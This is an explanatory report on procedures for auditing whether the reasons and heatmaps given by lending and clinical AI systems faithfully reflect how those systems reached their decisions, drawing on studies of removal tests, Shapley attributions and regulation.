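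Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. When Agarwal and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to comply with fair lending law, it gave fewer reasons for applications from Black neighbourhoods in Illinois than for the matched White versions (4.39 against 5.21). But it chose "Other", which an applicant can't correct or dispute, in 68.1% of the applications from Black neighbourhoods, against 41.7% of the White versions.

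The results may overstate what a lender would see in practice. The applications did not include credit scores or savings, so the models may have given more weight to the neighbourhood than they would with a full file. The researchers also used one generic prompt format instead of each model's own, tested only small models and involved no human reviewers. The study shows that a model's reasons can change while its decision stays the same, but its percentages don't apply to other systems.

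It also tested only the effect of the neighbourhood. To check whether the reasons were sound, an auditor could lower the debt-to-income ratio in cases where the model's output listed it as a reason, and see whether the decision or the list changed.

### An audit procedure for a lender

The auditor first has to establish how the lender denied each application, because the CFPB's rules on reasons depend on the route.

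| Route to the denial | Reasons the notice must give | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Factors the model scored | Rerun the model |
| Automatic rule, for example on bankruptcy | That specific factor | Rerun the rule |
| Human review after a passing score | Factors the reviewer considered | Compare the notice with the file and the reviewer's notes |
| Score in a middle band, followed by human review | Factors from both stages | Rerun the model for its part and check the file for the rest |

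A model run can't confirm a reason that came from a loan officer, even if the model also scored that factor.

The auditor should sample denials at random within each decision route, because a simple random sample may contain very few from the less common routes. Suppose a lender made 10,000 denials in a year, with 8,000 by score, 1,500 in the middle band and 500 by automatic rule. The auditor checks 100 from each route and finds faulty notices in 3%, 12% and 30% of them, respectively. Weighting each rate by its route's share of denials gives an estimate of 5.7% for the lender as a whole (0.80 × 3% + 0.15 × 12% + 0.05 × 30%). An unweighted average would give 15%. The auditor should put denials that led to complaints in a separate group.

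Besides the records that any check needs, the auditor obtains the table that converts the model's fields into the reasons given on the notice, because it can introduce errors even when the calculation is right. For example, if the model scored the number of accounts opened in the past year but the notice lists "length of credit history", the auditor could change the wrong field, rerun the model and wrongly find no effect. The auditor also checks that the model scored every factor on the notice.

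The auditor recalculates the reasons using the lender's own method and reference. If the results don't match the notice, the lender's process contains an error, regardless of which method is right. The auditor then repeats the calculation with two other references, the average of applicants who only just passed and the average of all applicants. If the leading reasons stay the same, the choice of reference matters little in that case.

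The auditor resets each listed factor alone, then all of them together, and records both the decision and the log-odds each time. The auditor also repeats these tests on the unlisted factors.

An omission is clearest when an unlisted factor outranks a listed one on two measures, its effect when reset alone and its Shapley share, under each reference tested. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a notice that listed inquiries but not delinquency would fail on both measures, by 3 to 2.5. The actual notice, which omitted credit use, fails only on the effect when reset alone. The auditor should report that such a case depends on how "principal reason" is defined, and ask the lender which definition it uses and why. Before clearing a notice, the auditor should also change factors jointly to rule out masking.

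If a language model wrote the notice, the auditor compares every reason in it with the calculated factors and checks that each fact appears in the record. If a language model made the decision, the auditor must also keep the layout of the application fixed. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models the same loan data in several text formats, such as lists and full sentences, and found that the format affected both accuracy and fairness. An auditor who changed both a value and the layout could not tell which had changed the answer. The auditor should also compare the reasons given to matched applicants from different neighbourhoods, even if the decisions are the same.

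An audit finding on a single denial should separate what the check established from what depends on the lender's definitions. For Shanklin and colleagues' applicant, it could read: "Correcting the two listed factors lowered the log-odds by 5.5, and the model still denied the application. The model depended on both factors. Credit use had a larger effect than inquiries when corrected alone, but a smaller Shapley share. The lender has not documented which measure defines a principal reason."

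The auditor reports the lender's overall rate for each type of fault, with its uncertainty. If 14 notices in a random sample of 200 omitted a factor that outranked a listed one on every measure, the estimated rate is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. The auditor should also trace the cause of each fault. If 12 of the 14 came from one wrong entry in the table of reason wordings, the lender can find every other applicant who received that wording and send them a corrected notice.

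## Auditing clinical decision systems

Hospitals use software that suggests diagnoses, estimates risks and marks suspicious areas on scans, often with an explanation. A patient's record usually contains more overlapping evidence than a loan application, because one illness produces several symptoms and test results. If an auditor removes one of these findings, the diagnosis may not change, even though it depends on all of them.

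### "Cited-but-unused" concepts

This overlap makes *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* harder to interpret. In that study, six language models answered medical exam questions, each of which described a patient and offered five lettered answers. The models cited five clinical concepts per question as reasons for their answers, and Bolla and colleagues deleted the explicit mention of one concept at a time.

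Bolla and colleagues called a concept "genuinely causal" if the answer letter changed and "cited-but-unused" if it didn't. Their headline figure for causal concepts is 23.3%, but the results for the six models average 25%. The scores for the 716 correct answers (0.212) and the 184 incorrect ones (0.398) also average 25% when weighted by number of answers. Bolla and colleagues attribute the gap between those two scores to shortcuts.

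A model that uses every concept it cites can produce the same gap. Suppose a model chooses an answer if the log-odds in its favour are above zero. The log-odds start at −2.2, and each of five clues in the question raises them.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each clue | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds with all five clues | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Log-odds after removing any one | 3.8 | −0.2 |
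| Removals that change the answer | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The model uses all five clues in both questions, but the easy question scores 0 and the hard one scores 1. In the easy question, removing any one clue lowers the answer's probability from 99.5% to 97.8%, but a test that records only the chosen letter can't detect this change. Models also get hard questions wrong more often, so wrong answers would score higher than right ones even if the explanations were equally faithful.

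The published results fit this account. For the model MiniMax, removals changed 3.5% of answers on the 102 questions that were easiest for the six models and 38.2% on the 23 hardest. Answers that stayed the same across repeated runs were also less likely to change after a removal, as expected if a wide margin makes both kinds of change less likely.

The results also fit the shortcut account, in which a model may recognise a familiar case from one phrase and ignore the rest. Removing single concepts can't distinguish this account from the other, and Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues may remain after a removal. The evidence supports saying that a concept was not necessary for this answer, but not that the model didn't use it.

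### Comparison with ordinary variation

Some answers that changed after a removal would have changed on a repeat run anyway. Each model's consistency, the share of its runs on an unaltered question that gave the same answer, allows a rough estimate of how many. If the original answer was the model's most common one, a repeat run would differ from it at a rate of one minus the consistency. If it came from a single random run, the rate could be up to twice as high.

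| Model | Answers changed by removal | Changes expected from repeat runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 8–16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8–16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4–8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 17–34% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 9–18% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27–54% |

Only the first three models changed their answers clearly more often when a cited concept was removed than when the same question was repeated. For OpenBioLLM, removing the concept had no detectable additional effect.

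This comparison assumes that the removal runs used the same sampling settings as the repeats. The repeats used a temperature of 0.7, at which a model chooses its words partly at random, but the study gives no temperature for the removal runs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), a companion study of the same models and questions, reports 0.7 for the medical models' calls and no random seeds, but it doesn't describe the removal runs either. At a temperature of 0, the answers would vary much less and the ranges in the table would shrink.

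In the companion study, Purkayastha and colleagues put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each question, and 20.3% of 5,400 answers changed. Repeat runs alone would change roughly 12% to 24% of answers, so this figure is not by itself evidence of demographic bias. Some of the altered questions also made no sense. One introduced a 45-year-old white male and then described a 25-year-old woman.

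Bolla and colleagues warn that models can agree on an answer for different reasons. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average they shared only 8.8% of the concepts that either model cited. However, the concepts one model cited in different runs of the same question overlapped by only about 7% on average, so the low overlap between models is poor evidence that they reason differently.

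### Concepts that the question doesn't contain

The removal test assumes that the question contains the concept. In the study's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone. Its explanation included the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder) and hypoparathyroidism. According to the study, removing any one of the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism changed the answer.

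The case as printed mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor hypoparathyroidism, which the model inferred, and the researchers don't specify what, if anything, they deleted. If they searched for those words and found nothing to delete, the second run was only a repeat, and the changed answer reflects ordinary variation. Such variation is plausible, because one of three rewordings of this question also changed the answer. If they deleted the answer option about parathyroid hormone, the model could no longer choose it. If they deleted every finding that suggests the syndrome, they removed several concepts at once.

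In the published results, removing a concept changed the answer for three out of five concepts. Excluding the two inferred conditions leaves one out of three. An auditor should trace each inferred diagnosis to the findings that support it and remove those findings together. To test whether the diagnosis itself affects the answer as an intermediate step, the auditor can edit it in the model's reasoning text.

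### A test that would separate the readings

A follow-up study could use the same 150 questions. Two clinicians would mark which cited concepts appear in each question, group phrases that express the same finding, and choose uncited phrases of similar length for comparison. The researchers would run every version of each question 20 times at one stated temperature and record the probability of each answer letter where available.

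| Version of the question | If the cited concepts are unused | If they are used but redundant with one another |
|---|---|---|
| One cited concept removed | No change in probability | Probability may fall, but the letter usually stays |
| All cited concepts removed | Answer stays | Answer changes |
| Matching uncited phrases removed | Answer may change | Answer usually stays |
| Only the cited concepts kept | Answer may change | Answer stays |

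The original question and a harmless rewording would provide baselines. A version with the answer options but no patient would identify questions the model can answer without the case. With five single removals, this makes 11 versions, or 33,000 runs per model. If removing all the cited concepts changes the answer, at least one of them mattered, and restoring them one at a time can show which are enough to bring back the original answer.

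Cited concepts may also be redundant with uncited ones. Removing all the cited concepts would then leave the answer unchanged, even if the model had used them. The researchers would need to remove together all the concepts, cited and uncited, that support the same diagnosis.

Other tests of medical reasoning have the same limitation. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) redacted one reasoning step at a time on 100 medical exam questions and counted a step as causal if the answer changed. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) report in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that only about 10% of steps were causal by this measure. They note that some of the other steps may have been redundant, and that removing steps improved answers about as often as it harmed them. Random variation between runs would produce the same balance.

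*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models' reasoning reflected clinically meaningful edits to a question. The reasoning mentioned the new wording in only 10.5% of cases. Corrupting the reasoning text changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points in 11 of 14 models. The share of individual answers that changed may be larger, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong.

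### Symptom descriptions

Clear probabilities make redundancy easier to see. In *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, Ahmed (2026) trained a model to choose among 24 diseases, then removed one clause at a time from four short symptom descriptions.

| Description | Clause removed | Probability before | Probability after | New top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
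| Psoriasis | Dry silvery scales peeling off | Over 99.99% | 0.12% | Impetigo |
| Psoriasis | Itchy red rash | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | None |
| Arthritis | Painful swelling in the joints | 98.69% | 8.18% | Cervical spondylosis |
| Malaria | Severe shaking chills | 99.98% | 99.96% | None |
| Malaria | Drenching sweat | 99.98% | 99.98% | None |

The malaria description mentions chills, high fever, sweating and a return of symptoms every two days. Removing any one of these changes the model's probability of malaria by at most 0.02 percentage points. Bolla and colleagues' rule would label all four "unused", although together they are the evidence for malaria. Removing the chills roughly halves the odds of malaria, from about 5,000 to 1 to about 2,500 to 1, so mentioning them does affect the model's output.

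Ahmed did not remove clauses jointly, so redundancy is likely but unconfirmed. Ahmed also wrote the four descriptions so that their clauses would be easy to separate. A large response to a removed clause doesn't mean the model's judgement is sound. Without the scales, the psoriasis description mentions only an itchy, cracked rash that sometimes bleeds, yet the model gave impetigo a probability of 99.59%. Ahmed notes that a clinician would probably keep several possibilities open.

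### Medical images

Explanations of image models are usually heatmaps, which colour the regions that supposedly mattered. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested such heatmaps on vision-language models asked whether chest X-rays showed particular findings. They divided each image into a grid of up to 256 patches, covered one patch at a time with grey and measured how far the model's preference for its answer fell. For three versions of MedGemma, the rank correlation between these effects and the attention heatmap ranged from −0.17 to −0.05, so the highlighted patches tended to matter slightly less than the others.

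Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but 99.1% of its answers stayed the same when it received only the text of the question. Its heatmap correlated with tiny effects in a model that barely used the image. An auditor can detect this problem by withholding the whole image before testing any region.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used two conventional X-ray classifiers as positive controls. The classifiers' heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines better than shuffled heatmaps did, which shows that the comparison with outlines can detect a well-placed heatmap, but not that the patch test can identify a faithful one. Because the patch test covers one patch at a time, it can also miss findings that span many patches, such as an enlarged heart. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06, so the direction of the result depended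 on the dataset.

Their test of CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays, handles redundancy better. They covered the whole area that radiologists had marked and compared the effect with that of covering a random area of the same size. On one dataset, covering the marked area lowered the model's preference for its answer by 0.57 more than covering the random area when they used grey, and by 0.69 more when they used a blur. On another dataset, the difference was 0.04, with a 95% interval that included zero. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result from published images will hold for its own images.

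When part of an image is removed to test an explanation, what replaces it matters as much as which part is removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans in the order given by a heatmap and averaged the model's confidence as patches were removed. A faithful heatmap should produce a lower average than a random order. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM heatmaps.

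| How the patch was removed | Random order | Grad-CAM order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Excluded from the model's attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

The "black" value lay far below any brightness in the test scans, so blacking out patches in any order quickly disrupted the model. An auditor who used only black would conclude that the heatmap was hardly better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues prefer excluding patches from the model's attention, which avoids unnatural brightness values but requires access to the model's internals. An outside auditor could instead use the darkest value in each scan, which gave nearly as large a difference.

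Checking a heatmap against a radiologist's markings is a poor substitute for testing whether the highlighted regions affect the classifier's score. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) evaluated PACE, a method that combines a classifier's heatmap with a separate measure of how unusual each region looks. PACE agreed better with radiologists when the standard for overlap was loose, but in all three classifiers tested, it was worse than an older method at identifying the regions whose removal changed the score. The classifier never received the measure of unusualness, so adding it made the heatmap more plausible but less faithful to how the classifier produced its score.

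### Risk models that use patient records

Models that read structured records are easier to alter, but the fields in those records also overlap. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) examined a model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. It has 207 rules and 79 inputs, and several rules can apply to the same patient. For 3,670 patients, they replaced up to ten of the highest-ranked inputs with values from other patients and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell.

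| Ranking of the inputs | Average fall in probability | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.378 | 35.0% |
| Number of appearances in the active rules | 0.299 | 27.8% |
| The researchers' new weighting | 0.259 | 24.4% |
| LIME | 0.225 | 20.7% |
| Random order | 0.039 | 3.9% |
| Lowest-ranked inputs first | 0.025 | 2.1% |

All four explanations clearly beat the random order, but the comparison probably overstates their advantage. Many inputs are yes-or-no columns, such as whether a patient had a particular type of surgery, so replacing a value with another patient's often changes nothing. Replacements in random order would therefore leave much of the record unaltered. A stricter baseline would count only replacements that change a value.

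The rankings agreed only weakly with the effects of changing one input at a time, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.34. Umbrico and colleagues attribute this partly to overlapping rules, since when one rule stops applying, another active rule may still support the same prediction. An auditor can read this system's rules to see which inputs appear in the active ones. Those inputs helped support the prediction, even if replacing one of them changes nothing.

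The explanations also changed with the comparison patients. When the researchers drew a different set of 30 patients as the reference for SHAP, the top-ten lists for the same patient shared about six inputs on average. An auditor therefore needs the exact reference set behind the explanation that the clinician saw. The researchers ran the tests on a predictor rebuilt from rules they had extracted from a group of neural networks, so the results apply to the networks only as far as the predictor gives the same output.

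### Missing tests

A hospital record may lack a test result that the model uses as input. The software often substitutes a value, such as the average result, and the explanation may then attribute part of the prediction to a test the patient never had. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution.

The study used 307 people with mild cognitive impairment whose records were complete, and a model that predicted whether they would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid the results of every combination of four costly tests (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and genetic), then restored them to see how the prediction changed. Under five ways of handling missing data, the hidden tests received 12% to 23% of the total attribution on average, and 28% to 45% when all four were hidden.

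Filling gaps with the average gave hidden tests 18% of the credit when the explanation used real patients as its reference. The method appeared to solve the problem when the explanation used the average as its reference instead, because the filled-in values then matched the reference and hidden tests got no credit.

Kamalov treats any credit an explanation gives to an absent test as unfaithful. But such credit can describe the model correctly, because the value substituted for the missing result is also an input and may affect the output. The error is in labeling that input "PET result", which refers to evidence that doesn't exist. "Assumed average PET result" would be accurate.

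Restoring the real data also showed which tests were worth ordering. The PET result changed the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the model handled missing data, and the genetic test did so in 3% to 10%. Kamalov then had four language models write 51,200 reports for doctors. When the three smaller models commented on the value of a missing test, 71% of the time they wrote that it would change the assessment, but it did so in only 26% of those cases.

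When a program checked these statements and returned the wrong ones for revision, their accuracy rose to 69% for the smaller models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the program checked them against the patient's hidden results, which a hospital would not have. The program could instead enter a range of results from similar patients and report how often the prediction would change.

Naming the missing tests in the prompt is simpler, and it raised the share of absent tests that the smaller models acknowledged from 48% to 88%. But it can also lead these models to describe a test as unavailable when the record includes its result, which happened in 3.0% of their reports on complete records.

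### Whether explanations change clinicians' decisions

How clinicians use explanations is a separate question from whether those explanations are faithful, and experiments on it can be scarce. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for analysing patients' voices, found that none of 30 studies had tested explanations with their intended users.

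People's opinions of an explanation don't settle the question either. In Umbrico and colleagues' study, 29 participants rated charts of risk factors as clearer and more useful than the model's raw rules. But the weighting behind the charts had done worse in the replacement test than counting how often each factor appeared in the rules, and nobody measured the participants' decisions.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) measured clinicians' decisions. In the study, 457 US hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed some patients unaided and others with a prediction from an AI model. A randomly assigned group also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions. Some of the models were deliberately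 biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

| Help given | Change in accuracy from the unaided 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The predictions changed the clinicians' diagnoses, but the heatmaps made no clear difference. With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 percentage points of accuracy (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), a result consistent with either a useful benefit or a small harm. A faithful heatmap may fail to help because it shows where a model responded to the image but not what it inferred there. The clinicians may still have used the heatmaps, with some making better decisions because of them and others making worse ones.

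### What device rules require

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device in the US. One condition is that health professionals must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as the chest X-ray and MRI models.

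The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends describing in plain language the software's logic, its data and how the developer validated it, and telling the user about missing or unusual patient data. It does not prescribe a test of whether the stated basis matches the model's behaviour. Without such a test, a doctor could carefully review a list of reasons that has little to do with the recommendation.

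The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended, but not an explanation for each output. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. These systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and human overseers must be able to disregard or override it. For AI in regulated products, these duties apply from August 2, 2028.

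The separate right to an explanation under Article 86 is narrower. It covers decisions based on systems for a list of uses, including emergency patient triage and credit scoring. A device can be high-risk without having a listed use, so a patient may not have this right even if a high-risk AI device analysed their scan.

### A procedure for a hospital

The hospital should test a copy of the system that can't write to live patient records, because an altered test result could endanger a patient if it reached a real chart. The copy must match the live system's model version, settings and rules for filling in missing data. The hospital should also ask the vendor what the displayed reasons mean. "Main factors", for instance, could mean the inputs with the largest attributions or those whose correction would cancel an alert.

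As in a credit audit, the auditor draws a random sample and keeps complaints and cases near the alert threshold in a separate group. For each case, the auditor checks every stated reason against the record and marks it as a recorded fact, a model conclusion, a filled-in value or a reason with no basis in the record.

Two clinicians then group the findings that point to the same condition and confirm that each altered record describes a possible patient. They also set the smallest change in output that would matter, such as five percentage points of predicted risk. The alterations depend on the type of system.

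| System | What the auditor alters | Comparison | Follow-up after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads notes | Each group of cited findings | Repeat runs, harmless rewording and removal of uncited text | Remove all the cited findings, then keep only those |
| Image model | The whole highlighted area, with at least two kinds of replacement | Areas of the same size and shape elsewhere | Withhold the entire image |
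| Risk model that uses records | Cited fields and the fields linked to them | Random groups of fields whose values actually change | Alter near-duplicate fields as well |
| Any model with a missing test | The substitute value, across the results of similar patients | The output with the default substitute | Compare with patients who had the test |

The positive controls should include cases with redundant evidence. For a language model, the auditor could use some cases where one finding decides between two diagnoses and others where either of two findings is enough, after confirming that the model responds this way.

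The hospital runs a separate trial to learn whether the explanations improve care. It could give clinicians past cases with known diagnoses, including some where the recommendation is wrong, and randomly assign them to see the recommendations with or without explanations. The main outcome is the accuracy of their decisions, and ratings of trust or usefulness are secondary.

If the explanations often misdescribe the model, the hospital can hide them while the vendor investigates, unless clinicians need them to use the recommendations safely. In that case, the hospital should suspend the recommendations too. Either way, it should tell clinicians who have used the explanations what was wrong, since some may have relied on a false reason when treating a patient who is still in their care.
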